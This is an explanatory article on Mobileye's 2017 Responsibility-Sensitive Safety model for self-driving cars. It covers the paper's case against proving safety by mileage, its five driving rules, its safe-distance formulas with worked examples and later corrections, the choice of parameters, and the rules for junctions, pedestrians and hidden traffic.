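# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: the 2017 paper and its formal rules for self-driving cars

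## What the paper set out to do and how its versions differ

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules that a self-driving car must follow so that it never causes a collision. Three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology that Intel bought in 2017, proposed the rules in August of that year. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) limits how a car may accelerate and specifies how soon and how hard it must brake, given the positions and speeds of the road users around it. Amnon Shashua, who was Mobileye's chief executive and an Intel senior vice president, took the paper to the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul that October, and Intel's publicity described the idea as a "common sense of fault", according to Electronic Design's *Formula Accounts for Fault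 in Self-Driving Vehicle Accidents*.

The authors feared that self-driving cars would repeat the history of artificial intelligence research, which promised too much in the early 1980s, collapsed and then went through a long "winter". They thought this could happen if developers never found a guarantee of safety that the public would accept, or if they built cars whose sensors, computers and detailed maps cost too much to sell by the million. Much of the paper deals with cost, and describes a way of planning and sensing that needs less computing power and can use maps built from ordinary cars' data. RSS addresses the worry about safety, and the authors hoped that industry and regulators would adopt it early as a common standard. They left its numbers, such as how hard a car must be able to brake, for discussion with regulators.

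### Never causing a crash

The authors begin by ruling out zero accidents as a goal. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides, has no absolutely safe action, because one of its neighbours can drive into it whatever it does. The designer can't forbid the car to get into such a position, because any highway with more than two lanes will produce it sooner or later, and the car would have to stay parked.

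Human drivers accept this risk every day. The authors argue that what drivers expect of each other depends on responsibility, because in most crashes one driver is at fault and the other is not. If the car on the left suddenly swerves into the middle car, nobody blames the driver who stayed in the lane. The authors therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash, though other people may still hit it. The guarantee covers the car's decisions, but sensor errors need separate testing.

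### The case against proof by mileage

Most developers had taken a statistical approach to safety, which meant driving a great many miles, counting the crashes and showing that the rate was lower than that of human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought this naive, mostly for arithmetical reasons. They put the human record at about one death per million hours of driving, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. They then assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a figure inspired by aviation standards and by the fatality rate of airbags. They add that this is also the probability that an aircraft's wing comes off in mid-air. Checking a rate that low takes about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at an average of 30 miles an hour.

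The required mileage depends heavily on that factor of a thousand, which is a guess about public opinion. By the same arithmetic, a developer aiming for cars only ten times safer than human drivers would need about 300 million miles.

The paper's Lemma 1 shows why a clean driving record is limited evidence of safety. Let p be the probability of an accident in one hour of driving, with p below 0.1, and assume the hours are independent. The chance of driving 1/p hours without an accident is then (1 − p)^(1/p). Because 1 − p is at least e⁻²ᵖ in this range, that chance is at least e⁻², or about 0.14. The bound is loose, since the true value is close to e⁻¹, or about 0.37, when p is small.

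Suppose a developer needs a rate of 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour but has built a car that achieves only 10⁻⁸, which is ten times too dangerous. If the developer tests the car for 100 million hours, or about three billion miles, there is more than one chance in three that it has no accidents. In that case, the test results could not distinguish it from a perfect car.

The lemma is correct, but it concerns a test of exactly 1/p hours. If the test is three times as long, the chance of a clean record when the true rate is p drops to e⁻³, or about 5%, which is the usual threshold for saying with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p. More driving therefore solves the problem, but a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires roughly 90 billion miles without a death to reach that confidence.

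The authors also hold that the driving would have to start again after every change to the car's planning and control software. Other drivers react to what the car does, so recordings made with an old version cannot show how they would have reacted to a new one. They write that, for someone validating the car, changing even one line of code makes a new system. This is the strictest possible reading, and engineers will often have good reason to think that a small change leaves nearly all of the car's behaviour the same. The lemma provides no way to measure how much of the old evidence still applies.

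The authors argue that simulation doesn't solve the problem, even though a computer can simulate billions of miles of driving overnight, because validating the simulator is as hard as validating the driving program itself. A simulator might predict one program's accident rate almost perfectly. The developer then installs a new program that, once in 100 million hours, makes an odd move that confuses human drivers and ends in a crash. Because the old program never made that move, the simulator could have matched reality in every earlier test without modeling how people respond to it.

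Their last objection, which is unrelated to sample size, is that when a self-driving car kills a child, people will want to know why, and a favourable average does not explain it. The authors doubt that the public would be satisfied even if self-driving cars had half as many accidents as human drivers.

Nine years later, mileage has proved more useful than this argument implied. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes safety figures comparing its driverless cars with human drivers over more than 270 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark for the same distance, a reduction of 82%. They were in 55 fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, a reduction of 95%. This implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about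 58, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently analyzed an earlier, smaller record of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It also found a lower crash rate for Waymo's cars, which had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, as reported in Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the only one of the four cities where Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers.

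Deaths are much harder to judge. Waymo (2026) counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, so the 95% is not a figure for deaths alone. The expected number of deaths is also small. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's 271 million miles would take about nine million hours. Over that time, the paper's human rate would produce about nine deaths and its target rate about 0.009. The lower American average, a little over one death per hundred million miles, would produce about three. Waymo has driven less than a hundredth of the 30 billion miles, and its cars keep to urban roads that the company has already mapped, a limit that analysts raised in coverage by Quartz (2026).

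Mileage can now support a claim that a fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets, but it is far from enough to show a rate of 10⁻⁹. Waymo's comparison also pools miles driven under many software releases, which the paper's strict rule would not allow. It counts every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever was at fault, whereas the RSS guarantee covers only crashes the car causes.

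### Three aims and five rules

A promise never to cause a crash means little until someone defines "cause", and bad definitions are easy to come by. One that always held the self-driving car responsible would never let it off wrongly, but no car could drive under it. One that never held the car responsible would leave traffic flowing and protect nobody. In the version of October 2018, the authors set three aims for their own definition:

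- It should be sound, meaning that it agrees with how people judge careful driving. In doubtful cases it may be harder on the self-driving car than a person would be.
- It should be useful, meaning that a car can obey it and still drive with normal agility, without blocking traffic.
- It should be efficiently verifiable, meaning that engineers can prove that a given car obeys it, without enormous amounts of computing.

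Verification is the hardest of these to achieve, because a harmless-looking action can lead, many seconds later, to a crash that the car can no longer avoid. The authors call this a butterfly effect. No computer could check every way the traffic might develop, so RSS limits what the car does over the next moments. The authors set out to prove that a car that always stays within those limits will never be responsible for a crash.

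The limits come from rules that any driving instructor would recognise. Mobileye distinguishes explicit rules of the road, such as speed limits and stop signs, which are easy to program, from implicit ones, such as keeping a sensible distance, which rest on common sense and vary between cultures. RSS is an attempt to put the implicit rules into numbers. There are five:

1. Do not hit the car in front, even if it brakes hard.
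2. Do not cut in recklessly; leave the other car enough room to respond.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where you cannot see, because a child may be standing behind a parked car.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Each rule covers a judgement that human drivers make by feel. For example, RSS calculates a minimum following distance in metres from the speeds of both cars, how quickly the following driver responds and how hard each car can brake. The authors claim that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the completed rules.

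The fifth rule can override the traffic code. Mobileye explains that when something suddenly appears in the car's path, the car must veer into the next lane if it can do so without hitting anyone else, even if that means crossing a line it normally wouldn't cross.

### From blame to a duty of care

The authors reached this list after fourteen months and several revisions, during which RSS changed from a method for assigning blame for a crash into a standard for how to drive.

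Versions 1 and 2, of August and October 2017, work backwards from a collision to the "blame time", the moment at which the two cars' positions became dangerous. If one car was following another too closely, the car behind is to blame. If the danger began with a cut-in, the scheme compares how fast each car was moving sideways and how near it was to the centre of its lane when the cut-in became unsafe. For example, if two cars drift into the same middle lane from opposite sides, the blame goes to the one sliding across quickly, not the one already settled near the centre.

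Such a test might be useful to a court or an insurer, but it is less useful for deciding what a car should do next in the middle of a manoeuvre. These versions also assume that both cars brake equally hard, which is not true of a loaded lorry behind a sports car. They leave junctions for later work, although junctions make up much of city driving.

By version 4, in December 2017, the authors had rebuilt the theory around responsibility. They now define a dangerous situation, in which two cars are too close both along the lane and across it, and a proper response, which is what each car must do from then on. A car is responsible for a crash if it failed to give the proper response beforehand, and if both cars failed, they share the responsibility. The proper response is a set of instructions about braking and steering, so a car can follow it as it drives. The theory now separates the weakest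 braking permitted for the following car from the strongest braking that car must expect of the one in front. It also covers junctions, using priority between routes. At this stage it has four common-sense rules, which cover the distance ahead, the distance to the side, right of way and hidden areas.

Version 4 also contains a disclaimer that RSS formalises the common sense of human judgement, not blame under the law. In its example, a car runs a red light and enters a junction in front of a self-driving car that has a green light and enough time to stop. The driver who ran the light may well be at fault under the law, but RSS requires the self-driving car to brake, and if it does not, it shares responsibility for the crash.

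Version 6, from October 2018, uses "danger threshold time" in place of "blame time", although the old term remains in a few definitions. Some of the substance also changed. In version 4, a car that has come too close to the one in front must brake until it stops completely, whereas in version 6 it has to brake only until the distance is safe again, which is much more practical in heavy traffic.

The fifth rule became broader in the same way. Version 4 already required a "minimal evasive effort": if another car cut in improperly, the car behind had to brake at a set rate or harder. Version 6 makes the duty general. The car assumes that the offender will continue its current behavior. If some combination of braking and steering would then avoid the collision and lead out of danger without breaking the car's obligations to other road users, the car must use it.

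The most visible change in version 6 is that it presents RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, the branch of law under which people who have suffered harm can sue those who caused it. The duty obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could injure others. Courts work out what counts as reasonable case by case as social norms shift. Drivers can't prepare for the worst that everyone else on the road might do, so they make assumptions about each other. RSS expresses one set of these assumptions as numbers. Shai Shalev-Shwartz gave a talk on formalising the duty of care on 25 October 2018, two days before version 6 appeared.

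This is less of a reversal than it seems. A court assigns legal blame after harm has occurred, whereas a duty of care governs conduct beforehand. A driver can breach that duty without causing harm, just as a car can break the RSS limits without hitting anyone. Still, the interpretation is the engineers' own. A judge need not accept it, and a negligence case over a car that kept to every limit could in principle still succeed. The legal language also didn't last as the standard description. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up paper that adapts RSS into a preventive braking system for cars with human drivers, goes back to calling RSS an interpretation of "reasonable human common sense".

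## How to compute safe distances and respond to danger

The simplest case in RSS is one car following another in a single lane. The front car brakes hard, and the rear car brakes after its driver or computer takes a moment to react. The safe distance is the smallest gap that prevents a collision even if both cars act at the worst limits the rules allow.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set those limits with four parameters. The response time, ρ, is how long the rear car has before it must begin to brake. During that time, it may accelerate at up to a_max,accel. After that, it must brake at a_min,brake or harder. The front car may brake at up to a_max,brake.

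### Following another car

A car that brakes steadily at a rate a from a speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops. The front car, at speed v_f, therefore stops after v_f²/(2 a_max,brake). The rear car, at speed v_r, first covers v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² during the response time. By then its speed has risen to v_r + ρ a_max,accel, and it has to brake from that higher speed. The gap must make up the difference between the two totals, which gives Lemma 2 of the paper's sixth version:

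d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)

If the result is negative, for example because the front car is much faster, the safe distance is zero.

Using illustrative values, suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, a_max,accel of 2 m/s², a_min,brake of 4 m/s² and a_max,brake of 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 metres during the response time, reaches 22 m/s and needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 56.5 metres, compared with 40 metres under the two-second rule. Halving the response time reduces the safe distance to 40.4 metres. With the original 1-second response time, the safe distance would be 81.5 metres if the front car could stop instantly.

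### A condition that appears only in the proof

The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, which is enough as long as the front car brakes harder than the rear one. If the cars ever reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the start or at the end. The argument requires a_min,brake to be below a_max,brake, but the authors state this only in passing in the proof, not in the definition or the lemma. Ichiro Hasuo (2022) repeats the derivation in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* and makes the assumption explicit.

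The formula can fail if the rear car brakes harder than the front car. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s, responds with no delay and brakes at 9 m/s², while the front car travels at 25 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s². Their stopping distances are 50 and 52.1 metres, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car is faster at first, and the gap shrinks by 4.2 metres in the 1.7 seconds before both cars slow to 15 m/s. A rear car that started three metres behind would hit the front car during that time, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's.

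Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found this failure and added a second calculation for the moment when the two speeds are equal. Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving*, found that the correction lacked a condition. The extra distance matters only if the rear car, when it starts to brake, is faster than the front car and would still stop sooner. In that case, the safe distance is the amount the gap shrinks during the response time, plus the square of the difference in speed divided by twice the difference in braking. In the example above, that is 5²/(2 × 3), or 4.2 metres. In one of their own examples, with a response time of two seconds, the 2019 correction gives 38.2 metres when 32.2 would be enough.

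The condition matters in practice because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest giving robotic cars a larger a_min,brake than human drivers, on the grounds that such cars brake more effectively. Raising it from 4 to 6 m/s² in the worked example cuts the safe distance to 36.3 metres, and the proof still holds because 6 is below the front car's limit of 8. The proof would fail if a developer assigned 9 m/s² to its own car and 6 to a loaded lorry ahead.

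### Oncoming cars

The rear car isn't always at fault. "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" describes a driver who keeps a safe distance from a stationary car, which then reverses at speed towards a parking space and gets hit from behind. When two cars move towards each other, RSS therefore requires both to brake to a full stop. Each may accelerate during the response time, and the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances.

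When two cars drive toward each other, the one in the wrong lane must brake harder than the one in its proper lane. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which applies the rules to typical crashes listed by the American road safety agency, gives the example of a car that overtakes by moving into the opposite lane. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the overtaking car brakes at 4 m/s² and the oncoming car at 3 m/s², and the other values stay as before, they need 183 metres between them, over three times the following distance.

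### Keeping a distance to the side

A moving car always drifts slightly from side to side, so no car could comply if RSS required a sideways speed of exactly zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore introduce a small margin, μ. A car counts as having no sideways speed if it returns to its present position in the lane before it strays by μ/2 to either side. If it strays that far first, its sideways speed is its average sideways speed over the time it took to get there. Because this depends on where the car goes next, a self-driving car can calculate its own sideways speed from its planned path but has to estimate the sideways speed of other road users.

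The lateral safe distance assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways until neither is moving across the road. At that point they must still be μ apart. Let car 1 be on the left, with sideways speeds v₁ and v₂ counted as positive to the right. Write α for the strongest sideways acceleration and β for the weakest sideways braking. After the response time the speeds are u₁ = v₁ + ρα and u₂ = v₂ − ρα, and the paper's Lemma 4 gives:

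d_min = μ + max{0, ½(v₁ + u₁)ρ + u₁²/(2β) − [½(v₂ + u₂)ρ − u₂²/(2β)]}

With illustrative values of 1 second for ρ, 0.2 m/s² for α and 0.8 m/s² for β, two cars that hold their lanes need a sideways gap of 0.25 metres plus μ. If one drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 1.03 metres plus μ.

The printed formula is wrong when a car is moving away from the other. Suppose both cars move left at 1 m/s, with car 2 following car 1. By the end of the response time, car 1 has moved 0.9 metres left and slowed to 0.8 m/s. Under the definition, it moves another 0.4 metres left as it brakes. But the formula squares its velocity, which removes the minus sign, so those 0.4 metres count as movement towards car 2. The formula gives 1.5 metres plus μ, while the definition requires only 0.7 metres plus μ.

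This error is on the cautious side and occasionally causes a false alarm when neighbouring cars change lanes in the same direction. Counting each braking distance in the direction the car is moving fixes it. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) still reprints the formula with the original squared term. *VLM-CASE* (2026), which adapts the lateral rule to keep a car inside its lane, avoids the problem by counting only speed towards the lane's edge.

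### When a situation becomes dangerous

A situation counts as dangerous only when the distances between two cars along the road and across it are both unsafe. Cars in neighbouring lanes often drive side by side with no distance between them along the road, and cars in the same lane have none across it, but neither arrangement is dangerous as long as the other distance is safe. The danger threshold time is the moment when the second of the two distances became unsafe.

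The cars were safe until the second distance also became too short, so that distance determines how they must respond. If it was the distance along the lane, the rear car must brake. If it was the distance across the lane, both cars must stop moving towards each other sideways, because braking would do little for two cars that are already side by side.

In an example with the earlier values, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s. One moves into the other's lane 70 metres ahead of it, more than the required 56.5 metres. It later slows to 15 m/s, which raises the safe distance to 67 metres while the gap shrinks. Once the gap is too short, the car behind has to brake, because the distance along the lane was the last to become unsafe.

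Suppose the first car cuts in only 20 metres ahead. The distance along the lane was already too short, and only the space between the lanes kept the situation safe. The car cutting in must stop moving sideways. The other car already complies by holding its lane. If they collide because the first car keeps moving over, the first car is responsible, even though the other car hits it from behind.

These duties make up the basic proper response:

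- Along the lane, the rear car may accelerate by at most a_max,accel during the response time. It must then brake at a_min,brake or harder until the distance is safe, and if it has stopped, it must not set off again while the situation is dangerous. The front car must not brake harder than a_max,brake.
- Across the lane, both cars must keep their sideways acceleration within α during the response time and then brake sideways at β or harder. Once the sideways movement has stopped, they may move apart but not closer. A real car can't end a sideways movement abruptly, so it may brake harder at first and more gently later, provided it drifts no further in total.

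In traffic, the car calculates its response to each nearby car separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because RSS never requires it to speed up in response to another car. If RSS required a car to accelerate away from one approaching fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front, and the computer would have to work out a response to all the cars at once.

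### When the other driver does not respond

In the second cut-in, the basic response doesn't require the car behind to brake, even though it is now 20 metres from the car that cut in, because the distance across the lane was the last to become unsafe. The duty to brake comes instead from RSS's fifth rule, which requires the car to get out of danger if it can do so without breaking its obligations to others.

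The car predicts the offender's path by assuming the offender will keep its current acceleration or, if it is slowing down, will stop and remain stopped. An evasive plan covers a set period. It is legal if its initial accelerations respect the basic proper response to every other road user and if it stays within the general limits on braking, acceleration and sideways movement.

In the example, gentle braking is enough. If the intruder holds 20 m/s and the car behind brakes at 2 m/s², the distance becomes safe again after about 2.6 seconds. By then the car behind has slowed to just under 15 m/s and the gap has grown to almost 27 metres.

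The duty applies only if the car has a legal plan. Without one, the car must keep to its basic response and is not responsible for the crash. The prediction is also crude, since a driver who has cut in by mistake may well swerve back. Another crash can still happen even if the car meets the requirement not to cause one. The rules let a front car brake at up to a_max,brake, so a car that brakes that hard for an intruder may be hit by a tailgater, who is then responsible.

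Swerving is harder to check than braking because the car turns as it moves, and its corners reach further sideways. The RSS formulas leave implicit which points on each car to measure between, and *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) specifies them. According to *ad-rss-lib Realization*, Intel's documentation for its RSS software library, the library does not yet include evasive manoeuvres and so cannot handle improper behaviour by others that requires them.

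### Choosing the numbers

Every parameter involves a trade-off between caution and traffic flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate this with a_max,brake, the hardest braking assumed of the car ahead. If that car brakes harder, the guarantee fails, so a higher limit is safer. But an unlimited value would require treating every car ahead as stationary. The table applies several parameter choices to the worked example at 20 m/s. The last column shows how many cars per hour could use a lane if each were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the safe distance.

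| Assumption | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 56.5 m | 1,180 |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m | 1,600 |
| Rear car must brake at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1,760 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 1,090 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m | 840 |

The authors leave these values to regulators because the values determine what every driver may assume about the others. They would allow different values for robotic cars and for wet or icy roads. Intel's engineers instead used the same constants for all cars in their library. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* explains that other drivers can't know what the self-driving car intends, and that a shorter distance based on private knowledge would intrude on their safe space. Common constants also prevent the failure with unequal brakes, as long as a_min,brake stays below a_max,brake.

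Regulators have been slow to set official values. In January 2022 a working group of the IEEE, a professional body that writes technical standards, knew of only two relevant precedents in regulation (IEEE, 2022). A German rule lets a self-driving car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. With those figures as a_max,brake and a_min,brake, the safe distance in the worked example would be 49.4 metres. This is only a rough guide, because the second figure was never meant as a minimum braking requirement.

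The group's standard, IEEE 2846, came out in April 2022. For a set of common situations, it lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider. For a car following another, they must consider a limit on how hard the car in front will brake. For a car driving beside another, they must consider limits on the other car's sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. These quantities closely resemble the RSS parameters, but developers have to find the values themselves, which is hard. In the group's review of 30 technical documents, the maximum speeds for pedestrians range from 1.8 m/s for someone walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters.

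A later recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to choose and validate values. According to the IEEE working group's page, the standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction and does not guarantee the whole system's safety.

Response time seems the easiest parameter to set because developers can measure it for their own cars. Dehler and colleagues measured it for a car that can send its route planning to a nearby server over a mobile network. In 500 simulated runs, they placed an object in front of the car and timed its response. In 99% of cases, the car responded within 0.319 seconds when it planned on board and within 0.450 seconds when it used the server. In the worked example, the slower figure adds about four metres to the safe distance. They therefore let the car use the server only when the gap was long enough, and prepared it to switch back to onboard planning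 as the gap closed.

Their choice of the 99% figure weakens the guarantee, because the RSS proof assumes that the car never exceeds its response time. By their own estimate, at ten planning cycles a second, the car would exceed it about once every ten seconds. They consider this acceptable because the next cycle follows a tenth of a second later, and that is reasonable engineering. The simulation left out the time for sensing and object detection. In the real car, the figures were about 0.49 and 0.57 seconds after removing a deliberate safety-test offset of 0.3 seconds.

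### Slopes, ice and worn brakes

A car may also fail to brake as hard as the formula requires. Koopman and colleagues, including Intel employee Jack Weast, examined the physics in a project that Intel funded. Friction between the tyres and the road limits braking. On a descent, the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forward. A surface that allows braking at 4.9 m/s² on the level allows only about 3.9 m/s² on a one-in-ten descent, which is less than the 4 m/s² in the worked example.

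In a bend, the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car and have less left for braking. RSS sets separate limits on acceleration along and across the lane, but the same tyres must provide both. Brakes also weaken when they overheat, get wet or wear out. The car in front may have better tyres than assumed. In snow, it may brake on a cleared wheel track while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

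Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe distance between two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of half a second. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more, where g is the acceleration of gravity, and the front car at no more than 1 g, the safe distance is 40.5 metres. If the rear car may be on ice and able to brake at only 0.05 g, the distance rises to 695 metres. Assuming ice on every road would therefore keep cars at this speed more than half a kilometre apart even on a dry summer day.

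They propose dividing the conditions in which a car may drive into many small sets, which they call micro-ODDs after the industry's term "operational design domain". Dry, flat road might be one set and icy hills another. Each set has its own limits and safe distances, and the car switches sets as conditions change, for example before it reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already allowed for separate values on wet and icy roads, but had not said how a car should know which to apply. *Towards a Formal Model for Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* (Elli and Weast, 2021) later surveyed the proposed improvements and criticisms, as well as work on uncertain perception.

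Under the proposal, the proofs still hold within each set, but the car might choose the wrong set. If it mistakes black ice for wet asphalt, the proof doesn't apply to the road it's on. Developers would have to use tests and driving data to estimate how often this happens, which brings back some of the statistical work RSS was meant to avoid.

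## How to apply right of way and allow for hidden road users

The distances so far apply when both cars follow the same road, where "along" and "across" mean the same for each. At a crossroads, one car's direction of travel is sideways for the other, and neither car is ahead in a shared lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore divide the road into routes. Each route has its own coordinates, which follow its bends, and one route may have priority over another that crosses or joins it. The same method covers roundabouts and motorway slip roads.

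To judge lateral distance, RSS marks out a strip along each route covering every sideways position the car could reach if it drifted during the response time and then corrected itself. The distance is safe if the two strips are at least μ apart. Where two roads cross, the strips always overlap, so safety depends only on the distances along the routes. Once both cars are on the same route and out of danger, the ordinary rules apply again.

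### Safe distances at a junction

The longitudinal distance at a junction can be safe in three ways. Whichever one applied just before the danger began determines who must respond:

- A car without priority can still stop before it enters the other route. When it has used up that margin, it must brake, and the car with priority may drive normally. If neither route has priority, both cars must be able to stop.
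- One car is in front, and the car behind could stop in time even if the front car braked at a_max,brake. When the gap becomes too short, the car behind must brake and the front car may drive normally.
- The two cars cannot reach any point where their paths cross at the same time. When they could, both must brake, along and across their own routes.

Suppose a car on a minor road approaches a junction at 8 m/s (29 km/h). As in the worked example, its response time is 1 second, a_max,accel is 2 m/s² and a_min,brake is 4 m/s². The car covers 9 metres during the response time, reaches 10 m/s and needs another 12.5 metres to stop, for a total of 21.5 metres. While it is more than 21.5 metres from the main road, a driver on that road may assume that it will give way. Even a stationary car must wait 1.5 metres short of the main road, because the calculation includes a second of acceleration before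 braking.

To join the main road, the car has to satisfy one of the other two conditions. If it turns in at 8 m/s ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h), it becomes the front car, and the gap must be at least 43 metres. If it drives straight across, RSS calculates the earliest and latest moments at which each car could reach the crossing point during an emergency response. If one car could arrive only between one and two seconds from now and the other only between three and five, they can't meet there.

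When neither car has reached the other's route, the sensible choice is to treat the car nearer to the crossing as the one in front. An earlier version of the paper prints the comparison the wrong way round, so that the more distant car counts as being in front. The paper also discusses two cars at 20 and 20.1 metres from the junction, whose order a tiny error could reverse. According to the paper, the order matters only when the distance between the cars is already safe, and in that case the order is obvious.

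A driver often can't tell which route another car will take, and RSS then requires the driver to check every possible route. Traffic can still move under this rule. For example, an oncoming car might turn across the lane, but other drivers may assume that it will wait if the turning route has no priority and the car can still stop before the turn.

The 2017 paper defines safe distances and responses for merging, but its definitions cover when a car is in danger and what it must then do, and offer little help in choosing a gap. Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024), in *eRSS-RAMP*, are too harsh when they say that the paper does not specify these distances and responses, and that it orders cars on two routes only in a broad sense. For joining a motorway ahead of another car, they require the gap to be safe halfway through the lane change, even if the car behind accelerates as hard as it may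 until then. If no gap is large enough, the joining car must stop before its lane ends. In their simulations, a planner that used these rules cut merging time by 73.5%.

### Traffic lights

In RSS, a green light gives a route priority over routes with a red light. In one of the paper's examples, a car with a red light is stuck in the middle of a junction while another car approaches on green. The stuck car is already on the other car's route, so it can no longer stop before reaching it. It now counts as the front car, with a speed of zero, and the approaching car must be able to stop behind it.

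With the values above, a car approaching at 14 m/s needs 47 metres to stop. Under the rule that "right of way is given, not taken", if the car is farther away than that when the junction becomes blocked, it has to brake, whatever the light shows.

Shashua (2017) writes in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* that a self-driving car with a green light would be at fault under RSS if it hit a vehicle blocking the junction, even one that had run a red light. The formal rules are more lenient. If the other car runs the light only 20 metres ahead, a self-driving car travelling at 14 m/s with a one-second response time can't stop in time, even by braking at 8 m/s². Unless it has another legal way to avoid the crash, only the driver who ran the light is responsible.

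### Roads without lanes

The wide roundabout around the Arc de Triomphe in Paris has no clear lanes, but drivers follow recognisable routes around it, so the junction rules apply unchanged. In a car park, which has no such routes, RSS considers the paths each car might follow if it brakes and if it continues. Two cars are at a safe distance if both could brake without colliding, or if one could brake and stay clear while the other drove on. In the second case, the car that can stay clear by braking must brake, and the other must keep going.

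During the response time, a car may make only a limited change to its steering, and it must then hold roughly the same curve while it brakes. If it were required to steer away from the nearest car, it could steer towards a third car.

### Pedestrians in view

For pedestrians, RSS uses the same method with smaller numbers. It assumes that in an emergency a walking pedestrian will continue in a straight line after the response time, while one standing still could set off in any direction. Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street, but cars have priority on a faster road with a pavement, where drivers may assume that people on the pavement will stay there.

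The paper's first example is a person standing on a residential street. If they take half a second to respond, and accelerate and brake at 2 m/s², they could move 50 centimetres before stopping. A car must therefore be able to stop without coming within 50 centimetres of them.

In the paper's next example, a pedestrian waits at a zebra crossing with a red signal. The approaching car has a green light and may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has its safe distance, the car must brake and let the person cross. If the distance is already too short, the car is not responsible for a collision, although it must still avoid one if it can. For example, at 14 m/s the safe distance is 47 metres, but a car that brakes at 8 m/s² after one second stops in about 26 metres. If the pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the car must therefore brake hard, because it can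 still avoid a crash.

The last example contains an arithmetic error. A pedestrian runs along a residential street at 10 km/h, or about 2.7 m/s. Using the same parameters as before, the paper gives a stopping distance of roughly 15 metres and concludes that a car should not cross the runner's path within that distance. If the car crosses farther away and the runner fails to stop, the runner is responsible.

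With those parameters, the runner covers 1.6 metres during the response time and reaches 3.7 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 3.7² / (2 × 2), or 3.4 metres, so the total is about 5 metres. Without the division by 2a, the braking distance is 13.7 metres and the total is 15.3, which is probably the source of the larger figure. The paper's figure of 50 centimetres for the standing pedestrian is correct only with the division.

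For a runner in full view, the mistake makes the car too cautious and changes who is responsible for a collision. If a car crosses 10 metres ahead of the runner and the runner hits it, the car is responsible under the printed figure, but the runner is responsible under the corrected one.

### Traffic hidden by a building

A driver pulling out of a car park beside a tall building may not see the traffic on the street. In RSS, the exposure time is the first moment at which nothing blocks the line of sight between two road users. The ordinary rules apply from then on, but the situation may already have been dangerous for several seconds. A hidden car could always be travelling fast enough to make pulling out unsafe, so a driver who allowed for every possible speed could never leave the car park.

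Responsibility-Sensitive Safety solves this by defining certain situations as unreasonable and letting drivers assume they will not arise. For example, a situation is unreasonable if a hidden vehicle's average speed along or across its route was outside set limits between the danger threshold time and the exposure time. The limits depend on the place, the road layout and the priority of each route. A car must also avoid creating such a situation itself, so drivers on the street must stay within the speed that others may expect of them.

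If hidden traffic travels at no more than 14 m/s, it needs up to 47 metres to stop for a car edging out. The emerging car must therefore creep forward until it can see, or be seen, that far along the street. Its driver doesn't need to allow for faster traffic.

The assumed speed of other road users greatly affects how far the driver needs to see. For a street with a 30 km/h limit, an earlier version of the paper suggests assuming that nobody exceeds 60 km/h. That requires a view of about 61 metres, whereas 23 metres would be enough if everyone obeyed the limit. The generous margin protects against ordinary speeding, but in a narrow street the driver may have to put much of the car into the road to see 61 metres.

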